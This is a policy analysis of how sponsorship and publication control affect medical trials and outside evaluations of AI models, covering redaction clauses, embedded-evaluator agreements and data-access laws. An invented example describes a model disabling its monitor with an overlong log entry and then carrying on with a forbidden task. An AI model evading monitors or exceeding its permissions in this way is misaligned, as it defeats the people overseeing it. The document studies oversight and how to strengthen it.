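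A larger project may settle some of this. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a database of 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96, which would mean that commercially funded trials modestly exaggerate intervention effects. The database has a serious gap, because 35% of the trials did not report who funded them.

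### Money or control

A company can pay for a study without influencing it, so the effects of funding and control may differ in size. The 2023 review by Nejstgaard and colleagues has the best evidence on the difference. Some of its eight studies recorded only whether a trial had commercial funding, while others judged whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial.

| What the studies recorded | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
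|---|---|---|
| Commercial funding in itself | 1.06 | 0.95–1.17 |
| Risk that the funder influenced the trial | 0.88 | 0.79–0.97 |

On these figures, money alone made no detectable difference, but trials with a high risk of influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, and a gap this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.02). However, the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, and the researchers called for confirmation because the result conflicted with earlier work.

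The 12% is not an estimate of the effect of publication control, because influence here includes the design of the trial, how the funder ran it and who analysed the data, as well as the writing. None of these studies isolates the effect of a right to approve, redact or comment. Kasenda and colleagues did compare protocols with and without publication restrictions, but they looked at whether a paper appeared, not at whether its conclusions were favourable.

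A good comparison needs company-funded trials that the company does not control, and these are rare. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, read the protocols of trials that appeared in The Lancet in 2008 and 2009. They found 69 industry-sponsored trials and only 12 that had industry money but seemed independent. Academics entered the data without the company or its contractor in just one of the 69. Siena and colleagues found no statistically significant link between having only company analysts and reaching a favourable conclusion, but nearly all the company-funded trials in their sample were favourable, so a link would have been hard to detect.

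Future researchers may have better material for studying sponsors' influence, because *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, recommends stating what authority sponsors and funders have over a trial's design, analysis and reporting.

### Does this apply to AI evaluation?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared company-supported and independent evaluations of the same AI models. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether sponsorship affects the conclusions of AI evaluations, or by how much.

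*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how companies might capture an evaluator. Invented AI companies receive different budgets to spend on submissions, and the evaluator collects their fees as well as money from funders. The researchers chose the budgets, giving the most to the two companies with a large parent and nothing to two others. A simulation like this can show how capture might happen, but not how often it does. The paper also outlines a study of benchmark sponsorship, which the researchers had not run.

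*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which outsiders often got substantially lower scores for models than the developers had reported. Developers frequently used non-standard prompts, which makes the comparison difficult. The comparison is also like one between a company's in-house medical trial and an academic one, so it provides no evidence about outside researchers who depend on the company for access.

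The small number of AI evaluations makes it hard to test directly whether sponsorship affects their conclusions. If the true effect were as large as the Cochrane ratio for conclusions, with 67% of supported evaluations favourable and 50% of independent ones, researchers would need about 130 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. METR's list has only 22 risk assessments. Researchers also can't apply Oostrom's method to this list, because METR's few assessments without company involvement cover different models from the ones it tested in partnership with developers.

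A favourable result is also harder to define for an AI company than for a drug company. A drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company wants high scores on a mathematics benchmark but usually low scores on a test of whether its model could help make a weapon. In cybersecurity, it may have reasons to want either, because a high score impresses customers but worries regulators. A study that counted every high score as good for the company would therefore classify some unfavourable results as favourable.

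Evaluators also face a different kind of pressure. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up approving whatever they see, sometimes through unconscious bias, as they say happened in financial auditing before 2008. This applies most directly to evaluators who charge the companies fees. METR doesn't charge fees but still needs access, whereas the medical studies mostly measured the effect of money.

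Outsiders can check results more easily in AI than in medicine, because rerunning a set of prompts on a public model costs far less than the $35 million it can take to check a drug trial. This should expose some misleading results quickly. For example, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed substantially from the one it released. Because the released version was public, others could compare the two, and critics accused Meta of manipulating the ranking.

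But repeating a test doesn't reveal how many earlier attempts a company left out. Before the Llama 4 release, Meta also privately tested 27 variants on the same site, then called Chatbot Arena. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck, the best score would on average have been about two standard deviations too high. Some variants were no doubt better than others, so part of the best one's lead may have been real. But this is the same kind of selection as publishing only the best of four drug trials, and doing it 27 times is far cheaper with a model than with a drug.

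The advantage of being able to repeat tests at low cost mostly disappears for the models that matter most to safety researchers. An AI company can give its chosen evaluator a model that nobody else can obtain and change the public version the following week, whereas Effexor is the same molecule whoever pays for the trial. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that outsiders had mainly tested models after companies added safeguards, so few people could check claims about what the models could do without them. Some companies have since given evaluators versions with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but only by invitation.

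This difference in access could hide a sponsorship effect or even make it seem to run the other way. Suppose 100 models all have a dangerous capability. A company-supported evaluator gets versions without safeguards and finds the capability in 80 of them, but withholds 20 of those findings to please the companies and reports only 60. An independent evaluator can test only the public versions, finds the capability in 40 and reports every one. Someone comparing only these totals would conclude that company support makes evaluators tougher, although in this example it led the supported evaluator to suppress findings.

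The gap in access may be growing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) criticizes the terms and time limits of current arrangements and describes tensions over publication that have already arisen. These evaluators will see far more than outsiders with paid accounts, so comparing the two groups' conclusions will be even less useful for measuring the effect of the companies' influence.

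Discounting AI evaluations by the Cochrane ratio of 1.34 would therefore be a mistake, but the causes behind that ratio are easier to apply to AI. An AI company can suggest a weak older model as the comparison, much as a drug company can choose a weak rival drug. The number of attempts or the computing budget an evaluator gives a model works somewhat like a dose, since too little can make a dangerous model look harmless. Companies can also withhold bad results or summarise them favourably in a system card.

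AI companies could test the effect of publication control more cleanly than anyone has in medicine. A company could give several research teams the same model, transcripts and amount of time. Half the teams, chosen at random, would need the company's approval to publish, and the rest would only have to remove named secrets. Graders who did not know which contract each team had could then rate how serious each report made the risks sound. The teams would have to submit their reports to an archive before the company saw them, so that blocked reports stayed in the comparison.

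## Agreement terms that protect the researcher's conclusions

A good contract protects the company's secrets and leaves the conclusions to the evaluator. Nobody has tested what companies do to the same paragraph under different contracts, but it is possible to work out what each contract would let them do.

### One paragraph under three contracts

In this invented case, an evaluator has tested a model that a company uses on its own systems. The draft report contains this paragraph:

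> In 14 of 50 runs, the model switched off the program that monitors it by sending it an overlong log entry, and carried on with a task we had forbidden. The company had trained the model on two million simulated office tasks that rewarded speed. We consider the model's behavior a serious failure because the monitor is the company's main safeguard against its own model.

The company has three objections. It regards the training data as a trade secret. It has not yet fixed the flaw in the monitor, so an attacker could copy the method. It also dislikes the word "serious" because it believes its staff would have noticed the dead monitor within an hour.

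| Company's right | Text that could survive |
|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | "In testing, the model sometimes interfered with a monitoring tool. The company has since improved the tool." |
| Redaction of any non-public information | "In (removed) runs, the model (removed). We consider this a serious failure because (removed)." |
| Redaction of named secrets only | "In 14 of 50 runs, the model switched off the program that monitors it and carried on with a task we had forbidden. (Method removed until 1 March: unfixed security flaw.) (Training detail removed: trade secret.) We consider this a serious failure because the monitor is the company's main safeguard against its own model. The company disagrees, and we print its reply below. The training detail may help explain why the model did this, but does not affect our finding that it did." |

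With an approval right, the company doesn't need a good reason for its objections. It can also trade them, for example by letting the report state the number of runs in which a behavior occurred if the evaluator removes the word "serious". The evaluator may even accept "sometimes" in place of the number because the alternative is no report, although "sometimes" could describe a model that showed the behavior in one run out of 50 or in 49.

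A right to redact non-public information does not cover the word "serious", which is the evaluator's judgement. But the company could remove every fact in the paragraph, because all of them were non-public, including the existence of the monitor. Readers would then see an alarming word with no evidence, and the company could dismiss it as unsupported. Most companies would probably remove less, but the contract lets them decide how much of the non-public information to remove.

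Under the narrow right, the company can protect both of its secrets and still argue about the word. It may be right that staff would have noticed within an hour. If so, the evaluator should take that into account and perhaps choose a milder word, but the evaluator decides. Withholding the reward for speed does leave readers less informed, because it might explain why the model switched off the monitor, which other developers would want to know.

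### Limits on what the company can remove

The narrow right depends on a closed list of grounds for redaction. A reasonable list for AI evaluations might be:

- instructions, prompts or data that would help someone cause serious harm
- security flaws that the company has not fixed, up to a set date
- trade secrets of named kinds, such as model architecture and training methods
- personal data
- test questions that would become useless if models trained on them

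Even strong supporters of openness accept some limits on publication. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its Canadian counterpart argues for maximum transparency but would still let evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and ways of defeating safeguards, to prevent misuse and keep test material out of training data.

A closed list of grounds for redaction stops a company from treating embarrassing findings as confidential, but it fails if one item is broad enough to cover everything. In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". The words "other non-public information" are so broad that naming intellectual property does not limit what OpenAI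 can ask to redact.

Apollo Research made a similar agreement with OpenAI that month. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule is useful against open censorship, but a company that dislikes a finding can usually point to something confidential in the evidence for it, and an evaluator would struggle to prove that confidentiality wasn't the real reason.

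Even a well-drafted list does not help much when the finding is itself the secret. A study of why a company's research is speeding up, for example, may reveal exactly what its competitors want to know. The contract can reduce the damage by requiring the smallest change that protects the secret. For instance, the company could remove a whole passage only if replacing an exact number with a range, or a technical description with a general one, would not be enough.

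Companies' one good argument against a closed list is that an evaluator who works in their offices may learn secrets that nobody thought to include. The contract could therefore let the company ask a neutral person to approve a removal that is not on the list. The company would have to justify the exception and still could not use it to change a conclusion.

A fixed review period prevents the company from delaying a paper by repeatedly finding new faults in it. Boots delayed Betty Dong's thyroid study this way for years before it used its right to refuse consent. After the period ends, the evaluator may publish, whether or not the company has replied. The company could most easily defeat this by restarting the period with each draft. The Hugging Face investigators sent OpenAI six versions of their report in about three weeks. If OpenAI could have taken 30 days to review each one, the reviews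 could have lasted six months. A contract should therefore set one period for the whole report and allow a few days for checking later changes.

Security flaws need separate treatment, since publishing one before the company has fixed it could help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That delay is fair for a flaw in a monitor, but it makes less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, because the company may not know how to fix the problem and the public may need to know about it in the meantime. Without an end date for the delay, the worst problems could stay secret the longest. In the invented case, the evaluator withholds only the method, until 1 March.

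A company can also give up the right to redact. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies which publication arrangements they had used, and one option was committing in advance to reproduce an independently written report in the model card without redactions. This would prevent a company from summarising only the reassuring parts. But the evaluator would have to leave out dangerous details without the company's help, and a company that had agreed to publish the full report might share less confidential information with the evaluator.

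### Showing readers what is missing

Visible marking lets readers see where the company removed something and on what ground, so the company can't turn a detailed criticism into a vague one without anyone noticing. In the table above, the approved version reads smoothly, and readers can't tell from it that the evaluator counted the runs.

Marks showing where text was removed are less useful if evaluators cut sensitive passages themselves before sending the draft, or rewrite a paragraph so that no gap shows. The contract should let them mark these changes too. Occasionally a mark would itself reveal the secret, for example by showing that a section on one model contains a long passage about an unannounced successor. The evaluator could then say how many removals were made in the whole report without showing where they were.

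Readers need a redaction statement to know whether missing material matters, because a mark shows only that something was removed. Without a statement, they may assume that a gap is trivial or that it hides something terrible. METR and other evaluators have usually given one general assurance for a whole report. It would be better for them to say, for each main conclusion, whether the removed evidence supported it, weakened it or had no bearing on it. Otherwise, a company could remove the evidence on both sides of an uncertain question without readers learning that the evidence was mixed.

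The statement is still the evaluator's own judgement, and another reader might have a different question. In the hypothetical case, the training detail did not matter to whether the model switched off the monitor, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding how to train the next model. The company must also have no right to edit the statement, or it could remove the warning along with the evidence.

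Apollo accepted an unusual restriction under which it can't publish what its staff learn in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. This is partly reasonable, because an engineer can misremember or speak carelessly, and a published remark might look like an official admission. But it also lets OpenAI decline to confirm a remark that is accurate and damaging. Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though readers perhaps wouldn't learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

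### Publishing the terms and reporting refusals

A right to publish the agreement's terms prevents a company from hiding its influence, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath through its contract with Epoch AI. This right is most useful when exercised before the work begins. Transluce announced its terms on 13 November, before its staff were due to start in early December. Readers therefore know in advance that OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and pays for computing, and that Transluce accepts no payment. They can ask why if the final report departs from these terms.

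Publishing the contract's clauses is safer than publishing a summary, which can omit an awkward clause. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described a contract, which its reporters had seen, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The more broadly a contract defines "confidential", the more information such a clause covers.

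Evaluators also need the right to say that a company refused or ended their access. Transluce may ask OpenAI for more access during the project, which OpenAI can grant or decline. Transluce will report its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is considerably better than METR's pilot, which allowed an exit without disclosure.

Reporting a refusal doesn't produce the missing data, and a company can always cite security as its reason for cutting off access. The right to report a refusal would be stronger if it survived the end of the contract and let evaluators keep their notes and publish what they had already found. Coca-Cola's agreements did the opposite by requiring researchers to hand over unfinished work. Even with these protections, a company could let the contract expire and not offer another, which would not count as ending access early.

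### Someone to settle disputes

The company and the evaluator will sometimes disagree about whether a sentence contains a trade secret. If the company makes the final decision, even a closed list of grounds for redaction can become open-ended, because the company also decides what each item means. If the evaluator decides, the company has to trust an outsider's judgement on which facts a competitor could use. A neutral person with access to the full text could settle the disagreement without making the secret public.

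Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, disputes about redactions or access go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it the complete, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's managers can't use redactions to keep bad news from the committee. But the committee belongs to the foundation's board, which makes it less neutral than an arbitrator chosen by both sides. Transluce does not say whether the committee can overrule a redaction.

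A neutral person can also take too long to decide, so the contract should specify what happens to the text during a dispute. In the invented case, the training detail would stay out until the neutral person decided, because disclosure can't be undone. The rest of the report could appear on time. The word "serious" would not go to the neutral person, because it reveals nothing confidential.

### Anthropic's pledge and its three tiers

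In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and have access to its systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted them to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for its assessors.

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

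On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, but METR could publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

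Anthropic plans to offer three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Evaluators at the lowest level have the least access but face the strictest control. This is backwards if the control is meant to protect secrets, because an evaluator who sees less has less to leak. Anthropic's explanation is that new evaluators still have to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. They may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could deal with those through a right to comment, and with accidental leaks through a right to redact.

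The approval right could also conflict with SecureBio's policy of not letting developers use redactions to conceal unfavourable findings. If Anthropic insisted on such a redaction, SecureBio could keep to its policy only by not publishing. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader access and publication rights after SecureBio's current review, which covers the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio therefore has to write a report that needs Anthropic's approval while hoping Anthropic will soon give it better terms.

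As written, METR's terms look much better, but a lot depends on what "narrowly defined" means. METR's November report on Anthropic's research described a right to redact any non-public information, which Anthropic used to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, but if they refer to the same one, the redactions were not narrow in any ordinary sense.

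METR also agreed in September 2026 to investigate incidents at Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, with a promise to publish the terms and the findings. That promise makes it harder to leave the work unpublished, because people expect a report. METR's list of updates showed no report by 5 November. This means little so far, since an eight-week investigation that started in late September would still have been under way, and the list omits some of METR's other work, including the Hugging Face report.

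### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI told Reuters in October that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR described similar behaviour by OpenAI in earlier projects, but METR's contracts at the time gave OpenAI a legal right to approve. OpenAI's statement is most valuable if its new contracts include the same terms.

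On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Their access differs by project. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and discussions with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, so its project is closer to consulting than to outside assessment.

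The most worrying published term is in Transluce's agreement, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will examine at least one such model. A redaction statement can do little about this restriction, because the agreement excludes the whole subject. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, an internal research model accounted for nearly all the agents involved, so a report under Transluce's terms could have described only a few of them. OpenAI's board committee would still see the full findings.

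Several critics thought the pilot broke a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September to give outsiders employee-level access. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could approve members of the research teams and choose which staff they spoke to. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, and OpenAI told Transluce it could screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A list of permitted grounds for rejecting researchers would be as useful as it is for redactions, if OpenAI had to say which ground it was using when it rejected someone.

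The limits on conversations are harder to defend. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. An engineer who wanted to report a hidden problem would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

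An evaluator's contract doesn't protect the job of a lab engineer who talks to the evaluator. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

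### The companies' case and the evaluators' standards

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments only where appropriate and wants them to be "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", which makes keeping information safe part of doing an assessment well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see what the public can't and to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

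This is a good argument for giving trusted outsiders deep access under strict security. It also makes their freedom to report conclusions more important, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the people who have seen it. A separate problem is the companies' worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

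The second measure would have few drawbacks if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organizations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then depend more on the one it chose. Observers could discourage employees from speaking openly, so an observer would be easier to justify in a room with sensitive documents than in an interview.

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would remove the main problem with Apollo's terms, though staff would still need to know that the company would not punish them for speaking.

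The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare agreements without piecing the terms together from footnotes and news stories.

A shared standard could also help evaluators negotiate. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and in November it offered its assessors different terms. While companies can vary their terms, an evaluator who insists on a better clause risks losing the work to one who doesn't.

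## Rules and institutions outside the agreement

If a rule binds every researcher, a company can't shop around for one who will accept a bad clause. In 2001 the editors of eleven medical journals, including *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tried to create such a rule with *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, a joint statement from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE).

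### The journals' rule

The editors cited the disputes over Betty Dong's thyroid study and James Kahn's Remune trial. They also said academics had little leverage with sponsors. In 2000, 60% of drug companies' research grants in the US went to contract research organizations, firms that run trials for a fee, and only 40% to academics. Many academics accepted terms they disliked because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else.

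Under the new rule, a sponsor could review a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to allow time to apply for a patent. The journals would not consider a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Many would also ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

The rule is stronger than it looks because a company signs the contract before it knows the results. The company wants a leading journal mainly for good results, but to keep the chance of publishing them there, it has to give up its veto over bad results too. The rule has no effect on a company that never cared about publishing in those journals.

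Enforcement was also weaker than the announcement suggested. In the formal requirements that accompanied the statement, ICMJE wrote only that editors "may choose not to consider" such an article, and encouraged them to look at protocols and contracts. Such clauses remained in use after the rule and were at least as common in the Danish protocols from 2004 as in those from a decade earlier, though the samples are too small to show that the rule failed.

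AI evaluators have no equivalent gatekeeper. They mostly publish on their own websites, and a company that wants credit for outside testing can describe it in its own system card.

### Compulsory registration and reporting

In 1997 the US Congress provided for a public registry of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, and many journals later refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance. An entry lists a trial's purpose, design and main outcomes, so outsiders can tell if no paper follows or if the paper reports a different outcome.

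A 2007 law went further by requiring the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the registry within a year of completion, even if no journal publishes them. Blocking the investigator's paper doesn't remove that duty. But the sponsor usually writes the entry itself, and the law doesn't give the investigator a right to publish a different interpretation.

Many sponsors have missed the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-government sponsors (odds ratio 3.08). If 30 of 100 university trials reported on time, for example, about 57 of 100 company trials would. DeVito and colleagues thought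 the poor record probably reflected a lack of enforcement.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The agency found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the law. That is lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, though the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial.

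The FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day, but the reminders were not formal enforcement, as Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) notes. The agency also rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The maximum fine for a year's delay, $3.65 million, would be only about a tenth of the average cost of a late-stage trial.

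A weakly enforced duty to report results still seems better than none. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of its 1,091 trials had posted summary results, and compares this with 77% in an earlier study of trials covered by US reporting mandates. The trials under mandates may have had better-organized sponsors, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

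### Whether the results changed

Heart research provides striking evidence that registration matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
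| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin suspected that investigators in the earlier trials had measured several outcomes and emphasized whichever looked best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the later investigators had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize, they could have reported success in 48% to 56% of their trials, close to the earlier 57%. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome.

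This explanation is plausible, but Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't establish a cause. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. They acknowledge two such changes. The NHLBI became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, and ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes.

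Their test of registration was also fairly lenient, because it required only that a trial be registered before publication. By their own dates, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so those trials can only have been registered after they started. The investigators may well have fixed the main outcome before seeing any results, but a reader can't confirm that from the registry. The trials were also government-funded, so they provide little evidence about how registration affects a company's influence, though 23 of the later ones had some industry sponsorship or donated medicine.

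Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones, even after accounting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results and no smaller effects in studies registered in advance. Those studies had larger samples, which should make real effects easier to detect and so could have hidden a fall in false positives.

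I put more weight on the antidepressant trials, where researchers could compare papers with the FDA's files. After registration became compulsory and other changes were made, a much larger share of the unsuccessful trials appeared accurately in journals. With registration, readers can see that a result is missing or that an outcome has changed. It is less clear that registration makes published conclusions less favourable.

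### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes beyond registration by giving researchers a way to obtain a company's data without its invitation. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), the national regulator in the country where the company is based decides whether a researcher may have non-public data. For most of these companies, that country is Ireland.

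Applicants must belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests. They must disclose who funds the project and show that they can protect the data. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or harm to children, and applicants must promise to make their results public, free of charge, within a reasonable time. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a formal request for the data and publishes an overview of the request online, including any later changes.

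The company can ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, commercial interests are not automatically a reason to refuse, but they can justify a safer method of access, such as a secure computer system that the data never leave. The company can also ask for mediation, which has a time limit and doesn't bind the regulator.

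Several of these rules address problems that outside researchers had with Meta and OpenAI. The academics who studied the 2020 election could not ask about a dataset they had never heard of. The DSA requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, although the catalogues need not be complete. OpenAI chose the Hugging Face investigators' analysis tools and their working days. Under the DSA, a company can't restrict a researcher's analytical tools unless the regulator's request explicitly allows it. Researchers can also ask for the results of a company's tests of new features on users.

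The system had hardly started by mid-2026. The rules for non-public data took full effect in October 2025. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a briefing from the law firm Matheson, said that the Irish regulator had not yet issued any requests and had reportedly rejected one application. The procedure can involve the researcher, a university, two regulators, an outside expert, a mediator and the company, so it may never be quick. Delay matters more for AI than for social media, because a company can replace a model before a researcher receives the data.

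Researchers have more experience with Article 40(12), which since 2023 has required companies to give eligible researchers access to data that is already public. The company makes the first decision on each application. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) says the access X did offer was equivalent to a product that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month.

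It took a fine and a lawsuit for researchers to win some access to X data that was already publicly visible. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting that access. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access for research on the Hungarian election. The group had lost an earlier case about a German election because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access and decide on applications faster. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) welcomed the promise but warned that researchers would have to test it by applying.

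These rules now apply to one AI company, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until about the end of the year to comply. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. A researcher might use the rules to study how ChatGPT answers questions about an election, but they would probably not help someone examine an unreleased model or an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

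### Access, audit and publication in AI rules

A law can require a company to let an outsider see its data, pay for an audit, or publish information. These duties are easy to confuse, and a company can meet one without meeting the others.

| Rule | Access for outsiders | Outside assessment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial-reporting law | None | None | Sponsor posts results within a year |
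| EU Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers can obtain non-public data | Yearly independent audit | Researchers publish findings, and the company publishes its audit report with confidential parts removed |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Free access for some outside evaluators | Part of the risk assessment, with exceptions | Evaluators can publish after a limited delay |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most powerful models, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the evaluation. Outside evaluation is required by the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the code as one sign that regulators recognise the value of third-party assessment.

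The code's exceptions are fairly wide. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The company itself makes the initial judgement on whether either exception applies.

The code protects publication more firmly than most of the contracts METR has described. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing, provided they act responsibly and follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure can't let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. This limit is close to the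 journal editors' 30 to 60 days.

It is unclear how far the promise would protect an evaluator who had also signed a contract giving the lab the right to approve publication. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

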